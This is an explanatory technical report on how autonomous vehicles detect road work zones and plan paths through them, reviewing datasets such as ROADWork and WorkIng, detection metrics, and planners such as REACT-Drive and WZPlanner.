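Whether a detailed map reduces the total number of errors depends partly on how much of the road has changed. Suppose that 0.1% of stretches have changed and that the map causes an extra error on half of those, or one per 2,000 stretches. The map then reduces total errors if it prevents more than one error per 2,000 unchanged stretches, for example by showing a lane line hidden behind a lorry. If 5% of stretches have changed, as they might during a city's paving season, and the map still causes an extra error on half of them, it has to prevent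 more than about one error per 38 unchanged stretches. This calculation counts all errors equally, although driving into a trench is worse than briefly losing a lane line.

This favours keeping a detailed map on most streets, as long as the car can override it. The two designs are closer than they seem from the argument, since Waymo describes its detailed map as one input among several and Kodiak's trucks carry a map too. Any car with a map has to interpret conflicts between the map and its sensors, which *NavMapFusion* notes may come from roadworks or from something blocking the view.

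It would also make sense for the car to require much stronger evidence to override map entries that usually last a long time than those that change often. A track will probably belong to trains for decades, while the position of a lane line may change overnight.

### What changes when the map is gone

A car that drives without a map can't be misled by an outdated one, but concept shift can still affect it. Its software learned from past driving how to respond to what the sensors detect, and that response may be wrong on a road that has changed.

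Kodiak says that crews often paint new lane lines without covering the old ones, and that this confuses some drivers. A truck that switches from an outdated map to the lane markings in such a place may follow an outdated line. Whether it picks the right one depends on how many such scenes its training data included.

Networks that build maps have the same weakness. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a study on a university campus, treats adapting to different sensors as a separate problem. The researchers also couldn't obtain a correct map of an area that had been under construction, so they couldn't train or score a network there. Construction areas can therefore be missing from the data for cars that rely less on prebuilt maps, too.

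A network can store something like a map without anyone intending it to. Wild and colleagues cite concerns that popular datasets contain the same streets in both training and test recordings, so a network can score well partly by memorizing a street's layout instead of inferring it from the images. To avoid this, they used Washington, D.C., only for validation.

A map-light car trained repeatedly on the streets where it operates could have the same problem. If a city rebuilt one of those streets, the car's network might still predict the old layout. This would be harder to correct than a stale map. An editor can delete a lane from a map in minutes, but the network would probably need new recordings and more training.

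## Recognising the work zone from camera and lidar

If nobody has reported a work zone, a car has to recognise it with its own sensors, even if it has a detailed map. Its software must detect objects such as cones, barriers and workers, and read signs and arrow boards. It must then infer from these that a work zone exists, which lanes are closed, and where the closure begins and ends.

Work zones are hard to recognise because they vary so much that no fixed set of objects identifies one. CMU Robotics Institute's *Robust Detection of Highway Work Zones* notes that some go on for miles, while others consist of one roadside vehicle and a few cones. The objects may also be worn, damaged or partly hidden.

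### How a detector can find every cone and miss the closure

Even a perfect detector would output only thirteen separate boxes for the thirteen cones in the freeway taper described earlier. The software has to group the cones before it can recognise that they form a line closing the lane.

Wullrich and colleagues' Berlin system groups objects by distance. German crews mark work zones with upright boards called vertical panels more often than with cones. The system assigns two panels to the same site if they are at most 12 m apart along the road and at most 1.5 m apart sideways. The 12 m limit suits the typical German spacing of 10 m, but the cones on the American freeway are about 20 m apart in the taper and 40 m apart beyond it. There, the software would detect every cone but report thirteen sites of one cone each and no closed lane.

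Raising the limit can cause the opposite error. If the software joined all cones within 40 m of each other in any direction, it would group the cones on both sides of an open lane, and the outline around them would cover the lane the car should use. The Berlin system's separate sideways limit helps prevent this, but on curves the system still sometimes joined panels on opposite sides of the street.

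In *Work Zone Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Shi and Rajkumar (2021) made an early attempt to detect the whole work zone instead of its parts. They found little earlier research, which they attributed to a lack of standard definitions and data. They therefore formulated the task, proposed metrics and added work-zone labels to nuScenes. Separate metrics were necessary because cone-detection scores don't measure whether the software drew the closed area correctly.

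According to Wullrich and colleagues, Shi and Rajkumar's method found key points on each object, mapped them onto a view from above and grouped nearby points. It then drew a convex hull around each group, which is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. Shi and Rajkumar compared versions that used cameras, lidar or both. Lidar was more accurate, cameras had a longer range, and the combined version balanced accuracy and range.

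The method's reported range was 27 m, which a car at 65 mph covers in 0.9 seconds. The Berlin system tracks objects up to 50 m away, a distance the same car covers in 1.7 seconds. At most three of the thirteen cones would be within 50 m at any moment, so the car would have very little time to recognise that they form a line.

More recent work trains networks to predict the boundary directly. Sahu and colleagues label each work-zone boundary as a cubic curve,

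y = a + b·x + c·x² + d·x³,

where x is the distance ahead and y the distance to the side. The label also includes the range of x over which the curve applies. Because the curve continues between the cones, it marks the gaps as closed too. Yan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Framework and Multi-modal Dataset for Roadwork Zone Detection and Geo-localization*, also aim to locate whole roadwork zones.

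### Building the ROADWork dataset

*ROADWork* (Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests object detection, sign reading and scene description on the same dataset of real work zones. The dataset contains 9,650 labelled images and 4,375 thirty-second videos from about 5,000 work zones, mostly in 18 American cities.

The researchers first took 2,338 pictures with a phone while driving around Pittsburgh. They then ran detectors, set to flag even doubtful cases, on 45 million frames of road-inspection video and picked 5,078 images by hand from about 100,000 candidates. A detector trained on the images collected so far found another 969 in BDD100K and Mapillary, two general driving datasets. The last 1,265 images came from a Pittsburgh bus, rural roads and drives at night or in bad weather.

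Annotators outlined the objects and recorded what was on 8,242 signs, which carried 360 different texts and 62 kinds of picture. They noted whether each arrow board pointed left, pointed right or was off. One annotator wrote all the scene descriptions in a standard vocabulary, such as "Work vehicle on left side of road." Because cones can also appear in places like car parks, the team tagged whether each scene was an active work zone, and about 80% of the images were tagged as active.

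### Detecting the objects

Precision is the share of a detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. If a detector reports ten cones, nine of them real, in a scene with twelve cones, its precision is 90% and its recall is 75%.

A detector also gives each detection a confidence score, and engineers choose the minimum score that counts. In Berlin, with a minimum near zero, the detector found 90% of objects on average, but false detections reached 6% for some classes. Wullrich and colleagues set a high minimum because a false detection could make a car brake unnecessarily. This raised precision to about 99% but lowered recall for barriers to 76%. Most of the missed objects were far away, and the car would probably detect them as it got closer.

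The Berlin system also needs to detect an object several times before accepting it. It requires five detections at 50 km/h but only two at 100 km/h, because a faster car records fewer images before reaching the object. It therefore accepts weaker evidence at higher speeds, where mistakes are more dangerous.

Average precision (AP) is precision averaged over all levels of recall and then over the object classes, given here on a scale from 0 to 100. A detected outline counts as correct if it overlaps the real one by a set minimum. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this overlap as the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. The standard AP score averages the results for minimum overlaps from 50% to 95%, so both imprecise outlines and missed objects lower the score.

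For each task, the table compares the best result Ghosh and colleagues got from an existing model with the best they got using their own data or methods. The measures for reading and description are explained below.

| Task | Measure | Existing model | With ROADWork data or methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline objects | AP | 4.2 | 39.0 |
| Outline signs by type, along with other objects | AP | 1.1 | 32.8 |
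| Read sign text | 1 − NED | 65.4 | 79.6 |
| Describe the scene | SPICE | 9.9 | 46.6 |

For the first two tasks, the existing models were "open-vocabulary" detectors, which can look for any object a user names, even one they weren't specifically trained on. The best of them, Detic, scored 4.2 on work-zone objects, while Mask DINO, trained on ROADWork, scored 36.4. Mask DINO's score rose to 39.0 after the researchers added 11,959 training images by using software to track labelled objects through the videos.

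Part of this gain comes from learning the dataset's names for things, such as the difference between a "tubular marker" and a "vertical panel". Xie and colleagues make a similar point about comparisons with models not trained on a dataset's categories. Testing one model before and after training at least removes differences in design. Grounding DINO, another open-vocabulary detector, improved from 6.6 to 37.9 and did no worse on Cityscapes, a dataset of ordinary streets. A gain that large probably reflects learning about work zones as well as the dataset's names.

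Labelling by hand is slow, so Ghosh and colleagues also tried outlines drawn by an automatic tool, the Segment Anything Model. A detector trained on these outlines scored only 1.2 points lower for workers than one trained on hand-drawn outlines, but 26.9 points lower for arrow boards. That is a serious weakness because an arrow board can show which way to merge.

### Reading signs and arrow boards

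The normalised edit distance (NED) is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn the text a model reads into the text on the sign, divided by the length of the longer text. The score is 1 − NED, so a perfect reading gets 100%. One model read "Keep Right" as "Keep Bight", which scores 90% because one character in ten is wrong.

Glass, a model designed to read text in photographs, scored 65.4% on work-zone signs. It read most nearby signs correctly but missed many distant ones. Ghosh and colleagues raised the score to 79.6% without retraining Glass. They used their object detector to find the signs, cut them out of the image and enlarged them threefold. The share of words read exactly right also rose, from 56.0% to 59.6%.

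The share of words read correctly on signs smaller than 32 by 32 pixels rose from 13.2% to 32.3%. In a camera image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 50 degrees, a 4 ft sign is 32 pixels wide at about 78 m. A car at 65 mph covers that distance in 2.7 seconds, so reading signs while they are still small in the image helps the car respond in time.

Edit distance can also understate a dangerous mistake. Reading "RIGHT LANE CLOSED" as "LEFT LANE CLOSED" scores 76%, although it would send the car into the wrong lane. A better test for driving would check whether the software got the instruction right.

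Two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did much worse than Glass, getting 11.9% and 4.5% of words right. Both found most of the characters but also returned a lot of text that wasn't on the work-zone signs. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the newest models.

Arrow boards cause a different problem because their lamps flash. A single image may show the lamps while they are dark, so the software needs several images to tell a flashing board from one that is off. Ghosh and colleagues list left, right, off and not visible as the states for their labels, none of which describes the caution display that crews use for work on the shoulder.

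### Inferring that a work zone exists

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, which generate text from images and text, could describe a whole scene. They scored the descriptions with SPICE, which compares the objects, their properties and the relations between them with those in a human description. One model, LLaVA, scored 9.9 before training on ROADWork and 42.7 afterwards.

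The trained model produced fewer empty phrases but still described objects that weren't there. When the researchers also gave it a list of objects from their detector, its score rose to 46.6. With a list that identified every object correctly, the score reached 49.9, but the descriptions still differed substantially from the human ones.

Two people can describe the same street correctly in different ways, so this doesn't mean that half of each description was wrong. Some of the improvement may come from learning the annotator's vocabulary. But the small gain from a perfect object list suggests that better object detection alone wouldn't solve the problem.

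Ghosh and colleagues used a simpler rule to search for more images of work zones. An image counted if it contained at least three work-zone objects, from at least two categories, that together filled 10% of the picture. With this rule, the ROADWork-trained detector found 411 work-zone images in BDD100K with 85% precision and 558 in Mapillary with 77% precision. Detic found 32 in BDD100K with 52% precision and 125 in Mapillary with 43% precision.

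The rule works for searching millions of images but not for driving. It would reject a view of the thirteen freeway cones because all the objects belong to one category. It could accept a maintenance truck carrying two cones back to the depot if the truck was close enough to the camera. It also doesn't indicate where a work zone begins or ends.

### Results in other places

On the images from other sources, Mask DINO scored 29.1 in BDD100K and 21.6 in Mapillary, which includes scenes from Europe and Asia. It scored 30.1 on rural American roads and 38.0 on the drives around Pittsburgh, many of them at night or in bad weather. Detic scored only 2.4 to 5.1 across these sets. Training on American data therefore helped abroad, although Mask DINO did worse there than on American roads.

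The loss in accuracy abroad could be larger than the loss in these scores. The test used only BDD100K and Mapillary images in which a detector trained on ROADWork had already found several objects. If the detector missed the unfamiliar barriers in a foreign work zone, the image never entered the test. A fairer test would use work zones that people had found without the detector.

### Lidar and cameras on a German motorway

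ROADWork's phone images don't directly measure an object's distance. Xie and colleagues released WorkIng in October 2026 to provide those distances. They drove a car with six cameras, a lidar with 128 laser channels and satellite positioning accurate to about a centimetre. The recordings cover 19.3 km by day and 12.7 km by night. People labelled more than 12,000 frames with 227,399 three-dimensional boxes, which give each object's position, size and heading.

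*Workzone3D* also combines lidar and cameras, and according to Xie and colleagues it covers many American sites. But it automatically labels only cones, barrels and similar objects, and its cameras face forwards. WorkIng covers one site in more detail and includes the surrounding traffic.

For three-dimensional detection, a box counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the centre of the real object. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over several distance limits and all classes, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Xie and colleagues combine it with three errors in the nuScenes detection score (NDS):

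NDS = 100 · [5 · mAP + (1 − ATE) + (1 − ASE) + (1 − AOE)] / 8.

ATE is the average error in position (in metres), ASE is the error in size, and AOE is the error in heading (in radians). An error above 1 counts as 1. The table shows the scores of three detectors, each trained on WorkIng's real recordings.

| Detector | Sensors | NDS, day | NDS, night | Barrier AP, day | Barrier AP, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
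| CenterPoint | Lidar | 79.4 | 81.6 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| PETR | Cameras | 43.5 | 44.0 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| BEVFusion | Both | 76.6 | 77.7 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The detectors with lidar did far better than the camera-only detector. By day, it misplaced objects by 0.87 m on average, about a quarter of a freeway lane's width, compared with 0.21 m for the lidar-only detector. An error of 0.87 m could put a cone on the wrong side of a lane line. Adding cameras to lidar didn't help in this test, possibly because the lidar already measured large, rigid objects well.

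The "barrier" class includes all the work-zone equipment, so these scores don't show whether a detector can tell a cone from a concrete wall. They also don't show whether it can read a sign or recognise a closed lane. Xie and colleagues split the recordings into short sequences and assigned each whole sequence to either the training or the test data, but all the recordings come from the same stretch of motorway. A detector could do worse at another site, even with the same sensors.

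Xie and colleagues left pedestrians out of the night scores because the night recordings contain only 39 labelled pedestrian boxes, all of the same two people. The slightly higher overall scores at night therefore don't show that detection was better, and they don't measure how well a car detects workers in the dark.

### What synthetic data added

One motorway site can't provide every layout, so Xie and colleagues also built work zones in CARLA, a driving simulator. The six layouts and their variants, described earlier, give 24 scenarios, with more than 45,000 frames and 850,000 labelled boxes in total. The simulator stores every object's position, so it can produce the labels automatically.

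The researchers then trained the detectors on different combinations of data and tested them on the real motorway recordings. One of the sources, DrivIng, contains real recordings of general driving made with a similar set of sensors. The table gives the daytime NDS scores.

| Training data | Lidar | Cameras | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real work zones | 79.4 | 43.5 | 76.6 |
| General driving | 55.8 | 22.4 | 15.7 |
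| Simulated scenes | 18.4 | 4.3 | 19.1 |
| Real work zones and general driving | 79.7 | 47.4 | 81.3 |
| All three | 80.8 | 52.3 | 85.0 |

Simulated scenes were a poor substitute for real recordings, but adding them to real recordings improved every detector, by day and by night, and helped those with cameras most. With the added scenes, the detector with both sensors beat the lidar-only one by about four points by day and matched it at night. Xie and colleagues suggest that the cameras had lacked training data, though their test doesn't establish the reason. They also didn't test adding the same number of real frames instead, so some of the gain could come from having more data of any kind.

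Xie and colleagues also tested the simulated objects on ROADWork's American images. Adding them to the real training images raised AP from 38.0 to 43.2 for Mask DINO and from 30.2 to 35.6 for Mask R-CNN, an older network. But scores for large objects fell by 3 to 4 points, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the lack of work vehicles among the simulated objects.

The size of Mask R-CNN's gain is uncertain. Its overall AP rose by 5.3 points, but by only 1.4 points at a minimum overlap of 50% and 2.0 points at 75%. The rest of the gain would have to come almost entirely from very precise outlines, which is surprising for simulated training images.

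### What public scores can't show about robotaxis

Ghosh and colleagues note that data and methods for rare driving scenes are often trade secrets. A robotaxi company may have many more recordings of work zones than either public dataset, and its cars may use better sensors. Neither the low scores of general-purpose models nor the higher scores after training therefore show how reliably robotaxis recognise work zones.

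Scores on the public tests also don't show how reliably a car recognises closures on the road. A detector that misses a quarter of the cones in each image may still recognise every closure, because a car records many images as it approaches, while one that finds 99% of cones may assign them to the wrong lane. To compare fleets, outsiders would need to know how many closures the cars encountered and how many they recognised in time to respond safely.

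Passenger videos provide some evidence of failures. Ghosh and colleagues describe one in which a commercial self-driving vehicle didn't follow a detour sign with a left arrow, and another in which it didn't change its path for an arrow board. They attribute both to recognition failures. But a viewer can't tell from a video shot inside the car whether the software missed the sign or read it but planned the wrong path. Passengers are also more likely to post a failure than an ordinary ride, so the videos can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

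### Misleading cones, signs, light and surfaces

Cones stored on a truck look like cones in use, but they don't close a lane. Software can often tell the difference because stored cones sit higher above the road and move with the truck. The low, flat lidar beams in the Berlin system can't measure height directly, but the system rejects a cone if the matching lidar outline is more than twice as large as the camera's box. Wullrich and colleagues added this check to avoid confusing cones with walls, and it would probably reject many cones on trucks as well. Cones placed behind a parked truck, however, show that the truck is blocking the lane and that cars should go around it.

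More images of ordinary streets can reduce such mistakes. Wullrich and colleagues checked about 100,000 frames in which an early version of their detector had reported roadworks, and found more than 3,200 problem frames. They added these to the data as examples without roadworks, and such examples then made up over 60% of the images. False detections fell by more than 80% and missed objects by 25%.

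The software can't read a sign that is covered or hidden by a lorry, so it has to recognise whether the cover is attached to the sign. An attached cover means that the instruction doesn't apply, but the car may need to follow a sign hidden by a lorry. The software also has to work out which road a sign is for. *Are Work Zones and Connected Automated Vehicles Ready for a Harmonious Coexistence?* warns that a camera may detect a sign meant for traffic on an intersecting road.

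At night, headlights, work lamps and reflective signs can produce glare that hides cones and lettering from a camera. Lidar supplies its own light, which helps explain its better results on night-time barriers in WorkIng. The camera-only detector's AP for barriers was 0.39 by day and 0.30 at night. Glare may explain part of the drop, but the night-time version also had far fewer labelled barriers to learn from, and the work zone had changed slightly between the recordings.

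Unfinished surfaces are harder because a car can mistake them for road. Lidar can detect the drop into an open trench, but fresh concrete may be as flat as the finished pavement beside it, and lidar doesn't measure whether a surface will support a car. ROADWork's object categories don't include types of surface, so a detector trained on them wouldn't learn to label wet concrete. Ghosh and colleagues show a similar problem in a work zone where an empty lane looks drivable and only the signs and vertical panels show that it is closed.

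In August 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, got stuck in wet concrete in San Francisco. Ghosh and colleagues cite the *New York Times* report as an example of how hard it is for self-driving cars to identify where they can drive. It isn't clear from the outcome alone which part of the software failed. The car may have missed the objects marking the work, or detected them without inferring that the surface was closed to traffic. Better cone detection would help only in the first case, but recognising wet concrete could have kept the car out in both.

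## Choosing a path through or around the work zone

A car that has recognised a work zone still needs a path past it. The planning software, or planner, typically generates many candidate paths, scores each one and picks the one with the best score. The car can take a wrong path because none of the candidates is right, or because the planner scores a wrong one better than the right one.

### Generating and scoring candidates

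A common method starts from a reference line, usually the centre of the mapped lane. The planner draws paths that follow this line, run slightly to one side of it or cross to the centre of the next lane. It then combines each path with several speeds. For example, five sideways positions in each of three lanes, at four speeds, give 60 candidates. The planner discards those that the car can't physically follow or that would hit something.

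The remaining candidates each get a cost, often a weighted sum such as

cost = w₁ · (distance from the centreline) + w₂ · (closeness to obstacles) + w₃ · (harsh steering or braking) + w₄ · (delay) + w₅ · (broken traffic rules).

The weights, w₁ to w₅, set the planner's priorities. Engineers can choose them by hand or fit them to human driving data. The planner repeats the process several times a second, so it can change its choice as the car gets closer to the work zone.

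### When the centreline is wrong

Suppose a crew shifts a 12 ft lane 6 ft to the left and marks both its edges with cones, but the map still has the old layout. The lane's old centreline now runs along the right edge of the new lane, and the next lane's old centreline runs along the left edge. A car 6.5 ft wide fits between the cones only if its middle is at least 3.25 ft from each edge. If the planner tries only positions up to 3 ft either side of each old centreline, every position would hit a cone, and the car will probably stop even though the lane is open.

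A wider search would include the right path, but the first term of the cost would still penalise it for being 6 ft from the old centreline. A lane closure is easier in this respect because the next lane's centreline is usually still valid, and the planner already has a candidate path that follows it.

Sahu and colleagues describe an earlier rule-based system that switches between following the map, the painted lane and the edge of the work zone. Engineers can see which of the three the car is following, but the system depends on choosing the right one, and its switching rules may not cover an unusual layout.

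WZPlanner normally steers the car towards the midpoint between the detected lane lines, which Sahu and colleagues call lane snapping. It switches lane snapping off within 25 m of a detected work zone and follows a path predicted by a neural network instead. The car covers 25 m in 2.8 seconds at the 20 mph used in their tests, but would cover it in 0.9 seconds at 65 mph. If the software misses the work zone, lane snapping stays on and can steer the car back towards the old lane.

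### Whether to enter a coned lane

This hypothetical example doesn't describe any company's software. A lorry has broken down partly in the car's lane. The next lane is empty, but a row of cones runs along its edge. Staying in lane, close to the lorry, carries a penalty of 10. Entering the coned lane carries an expected penalty of p × C, where p is the estimated probability that the lane is closed and C is the penalty for entering a closed lane.

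| Version of the software | p | C | Cost of entering | Cost of staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 10 | Enter |
| Better recognition | 0.8 | 20 | 16 | 10 | Stay |
| Higher penalty | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | 10 | Stay |

The car enters whenever p × C is less than 10. With C at 20, it stays out only if p is above 0.5. With p at 0.3, it stays out only if C is above about 33. Engineers can therefore correct the original mistake by improving recognition or by changing the priority, and the car would behave the same way at this one site. This matters for judging Waymo's June 2026 recall, for which the company named two causes.

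Neither correction works in every case. If C were 8, the car would enter even if the software put the probability of closure at 100%. If poor recognition gave a closed lane a p of 0.01, C would have to exceed 1,000 to keep the car out. But the car would then also stay out of a lane that was 98% likely to be open, since 0.02 × 1,000 is 20, so a few cones forgotten on the shoulder could keep it out of an open lane.

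The choice also depends on which candidates the planner has. If it could slow down and wait behind the lorry at a cost of 5, it would do that even with the original settings. Waiting also helps because p may rise from 0.3 to 0.9 as the car gets closer and detects more cones. A car that had moved over early would by then be in the closed lane and would have to merge back.

### Predicting where a human driver went

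Most research compares the software's path with the one a human driver took, because nobody has a list of correct costs for a real work zone. Ghosh and colleagues reconstructed drivers' paths from the ROADWork videos, projected them into the camera image and marked 20 evenly spaced points on each. The software receives the image and the first five points, and has to predict the other 15, the last of which is the goal.

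Ghosh and colleagues used YNet, a network designed to forecast where pedestrians will walk. It estimates a probability for each possible goal and then for paths to that goal. Part of YNet labels the image by type of object and surface. They trained one version of this part on Cityscapes, which has no labels for work-zone objects, and another on ROADWork. They then trained both versions of YNet on the same human paths, so the comparison tests how much recognising work-zone objects helps.

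They measured error as the angle, from the camera, between a predicted point and the real one.

| Share of predictions with an error below | Cityscapes labels | ROADWork labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5°, goal | 43.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.5°, path | 67.2% | 75.3% |
| 1°, path | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| 2°, path | 90.5% | 93.0% |

Recognising the objects helped, but about half the goals were still more than half a degree off. An error of half a degree moves a goal sideways by 0.44 m at 50 m and 0.87 m at 100 m, which can be enough to put a car's wheels over a line of cones.

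Ghosh and colleagues also show how the network fails. It sometimes picks the vehicle ahead as the goal, wherever that vehicle is going. It can't predict every possible goal at a junction, and it fails in heavily blocked work zones. In one sequence, the predicted path would have hit work-zone objects, and the network corrected it only when the camera got closer.

That correction doesn't show that a self-driving car would have recovered. The test was open-loop, so the software's predictions had no effect on the recorded drive. A human driver had taken the camera safely to the next position, but a car following the bad prediction might have been somewhere else by then.

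### Why a small average error can hide a closed lane

The usual measure in these studies is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between matching points on the predicted and human paths. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between the two paths' last points.

Suppose a driver leaves a closing lane over the last five of 15 points and ends up 3.66 m (12 ft) to the left, in the next lane. One predicted path matches the driver's for the first ten points but then continues straight into the closed lane, so the gap grows evenly to 3.66 m. The gaps total 10.98 m, so the average error over all 15 points is only 0.73 m. Another predicted path follows the driver into the open lane but runs 0.8 m to one side all the way. Its average error is higher, although it may be safe.

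The late turn in this example is realistic. *SAGE* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in more than 90% of ROADWork's turning episodes, the human path left its earlier course only in the last third of the predicted stretch. Most of the points therefore test whether the software can continue in the same direction.

The final error would show the mistake in this example, but neither measure uses the positions of the cones. Both also depend on which path the driver took. Ghosh and colleagues note that their dataset doesn't include every path a vehicle could have taken, so a good alternative path can score badly.

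Human ratings make it possible to score a planned path without relying only on its distance from one recorded path. Xu and colleagues supply raters' preferences for this purpose in Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, which has about 12 hours of driving in 4,021 segments. This test is also open-loop, and its overall score combines construction with other kinds of difficult scenes, so it gives little information about work zones.

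Researchers can also record the layout of the work zone along with the driving. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Road Construction Zones* (2026) pairs the paths people drove with signals from the drivers and the geometry of the work zone. With the geometry, researchers can check directly whether a predicted path crosses a closure.

### Finding the right path but not choosing it

Liu and colleagues separated the two ways a planner can fail. Their system generates 120 candidates per scene, 60 based on the visible road surface and 60 that also use the positions of cones, barriers and similar objects. For each scene,

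error of the chosen path = error of the best candidate + extra error from not choosing it.

In 87% of 2,306 ROADWork episodes, at least one candidate path averaged less than 10 pixels from the human path. In the 1,920-pixel image from the earlier sign example, 10 pixels is about 0.24 m at 50 m. But the component that ranked the candidates by their geometry often picked a worse one, which accounted for 53% of its error. Better ranking could therefore remove about half the error without any new candidates.

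To improve the ranking, Liu and colleagues trained a vision-language model (VLM) to report which lanes are open and which side the work is on, and then to draw a path. The software moves candidates up the ranking if they are close to the VLM's path, and the car follows the top-ranked candidate unchanged. A correct description of the scene doesn't guarantee a safe path. When the VLM named a side for the work, it was right 92.7% of the time, yet 2.25% of its own paths ended on that side.

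The system then checks whether the chosen path enters restricted space, crosses a line of channelising devices or ends up on the side where the work is. If it does, the system looks for another candidate with a similar score and position that passes the checks. If there is none, it keeps the original path and records an unresolved violation.

The full system reduced average error by 8.3%, final error by 12.0% and violations by 37% compared with geometric ranking alone. The larger drop in violations supports the point that distance alone is a poor measure of safety. Some of that drop is expected, though, because the final step corrects paths using rules similar to those that define a violation. The rules also depend on detecting the cones. Nearly two-thirds of the violations remained.

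This test was also open-loop, and the recorded paths don't include times, so the test can't show whether a car would brake early enough or find a gap in traffic when it has to merge.

### Using general-purpose models as planners

*Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-loop test on ROADWork in which six VLM-based systems planned the path themselves. Three used general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL), and three were built for driving (DriveLM, SimLingo and RoboTron-Drive).

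Liao and colleagues counted a case as a failure if its average error was above 50 pixels and its final error above 100, and a scenario as a failure if more than half of its cases failed. The systems failed in 70% (GPT-4o) to 82% (SimLingo) of scenarios. The study's headline figure of 68.0% is for cases rather than scenarios, which may explain why it is lower.

A system could exceed both limits, and so count as a failure, by choosing another open lane, without crashing or entering a closed one. With the same camera as before, 50 pixels is about 1.2 m at a distance of 50 m. But the typical errors were much larger than the limits. In the scenes that Liao and colleagues analysed further, the average error was 192 pixels, or about 4.7 m at 50 m, which is more than a lane's width.

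For that analysis, Liao and colleagues kept the scenes in which every system failed. They turned each scene into a graph of the objects and their positions relative to the car. Software sorted the graphs into ten groups, which people then merged into eight failure patterns. The table compares the average of the six systems with REACT-Drive, the remedy the researchers propose.

| Failure pattern | Final error, six systems (pixels) | Final error, REACT-Drive (pixels) | Collision rate, six systems | Collision rate, REACT-Drive |
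|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense cones or drums on the pavement | 318 | 122 | 14% | 0% |
| Dead end | 550 | 110 | 8% | 2% |
| Large work vehicles | 238 | 118 | 12% | 0% |
| Borrowing another lane | 326 | 38 | 12% | 17% |
| Lane shift | 392 | 146 | 6% | 3% |
| Overreaction to signs | 308 | 83 | 6% | 0% |
| Speeding up through the exit | 329 | 69 | 7% | 0% |
| Turning through the work zone | 514 | 127 | 8% | 12% |

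REACT-Drive builds a library of corrections in advance. For each past failure, a VLM receives the image, the failed path and the human path. It fills in a short list of rules, such as which side to pass on and whether to return to the original lane, and writes a small program that blocks off part of the road and picks a destination. If that destination is too far from the human one, the VLM tries again. When the car later meets a similar scene, it runs the stored program instead of reasoning from scratch. If no stored case is similar enough, the ordinary VLM plans the path.

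This reduced the average error to 55 pixels. Training Qwen2.5-VL further on ROADWork, or letting the VLM plan without the rules, left the error at about 200 pixels. Running a stored program took 0.58 seconds, while the further-trained model took nearly 18. At 65 mph, a car travels 55 ft while the program runs and about 1,700 ft while the model runs, so the model couldn't plan a path through a freeway taper in time.

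The size of the gain depends on which table is right. One lists the 55-pixel result under Qwen2.5-VL, while another lists it under GPT-4o and gives 86 pixels for Qwen2.5-VL. Without the remedy, Qwen2.5-VL's average error in these scenes was about 146 pixels. Its error therefore fell by a factor of either 2.7 or 1.7, compared with the "around 3×" that Liao and colleagues report.

In the row for borrowing another lane, REACT-Drive had its smallest final error but its highest collision rate, which again shows that distance alone isn't enough to judge a path. Liao and colleagues explain that some of these scenes involve turns, where a path to the correct destination has to pass close to work-zone objects. A path that is off by only a few pixels can then hit a cone instead of passing it.

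The method also seems to rely partly on having a similar layout in its library. When the library contained seven patterns but not turning through the work zone, the final error for turning was 275 pixels, compared with 127 when it included that pattern. The higher error was still below the six systems' average of 514.

Liao and colleagues also describe an experiment with a real vehicle in 15 work zones. They collected 100 images there and drew the correct paths by hand. REACT-Drive's average error was 64 pixels, compared with 128 for GPT-4o. The system didn't drive the vehicle, and the researchers say that letting it do so would have been extremely dangerous.

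### WZPlanner's test in a simulator

Sahu and colleagues ran a closed-loop test, in which each planner drove a simulated car and had to deal with the results of its own steering. They built their WorkZonePlan dataset mainly in the CARLA simulator. A person placed the cones and barriers and drove through once, and software replayed the scene in different light and weather. The dataset has 149,478 simulated samples and 5,178 real ones, each labeled with the lane lines, the edges of the work zone and every valid path.

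Their network predicts the edges and up to two candidate paths. A route command (left, right or straight) rules out paths that lead the wrong way, and the car follows the remaining path with the highest confidence. As in Liu and colleagues' study, choosing between candidates adds error. In 35 test images with two valid paths, the better candidate was 0.12 m from the correct path on average, and the one with the highest confidence was 0.25 m away.

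The closed-loop test used 76 layouts, each in clear weather, fog and a storm, for 228 routes. The driving score for each route is the percentage completed multiplied by a factor that falls with each infraction. For example, a car that completes 90% of a route with a factor of 0.7 scores 63. Sahu and colleagues compared two versions of their network with two existing driving models, SimLingo and TransFuser++.

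| Planner | Driving score | Average route completed | Perfect routes | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WZPlanner, camera and lidar | 64.5 | 87.1% | 76 | 47 |
| WZPlanner, camera | 62.8 | 87.5% | 69 | 47 |
| SimLingo | 60.5 | 74.1% | 87 | 71 |
| TransFuser++ | 26.0 | 49.4% | 3 | 261 |

WZPlanner had the best driving score, but SimLingo drove more routes perfectly. SimLingo did better on simple lane changes and merges, but worse than WZPlanner where the car had to merge, go around the work and return. When Sahu and colleagues allowed for the same layouts appearing in several kinds of weather, WZPlanner led SimLingo by about 5 points (95% confidence interval −2.9 to 13.0), so the test doesn't establish which is better overall.

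The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the planning method. Sahu and colleagues didn't train SimLingo or TransFuser++ on their work-zone data, and both models kept their own speed control. WZPlanner used a separate lidar to slow the car for obstacles, even in the version whose network receives only camera images. Some of the difference in collisions could therefore come from better braking.

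WZPlanner's network takes about 10 milliseconds per prediction, while SimLingo takes 727. At 20 mph, a car travels 6.5 m in 727 milliseconds, which is more than its own length.

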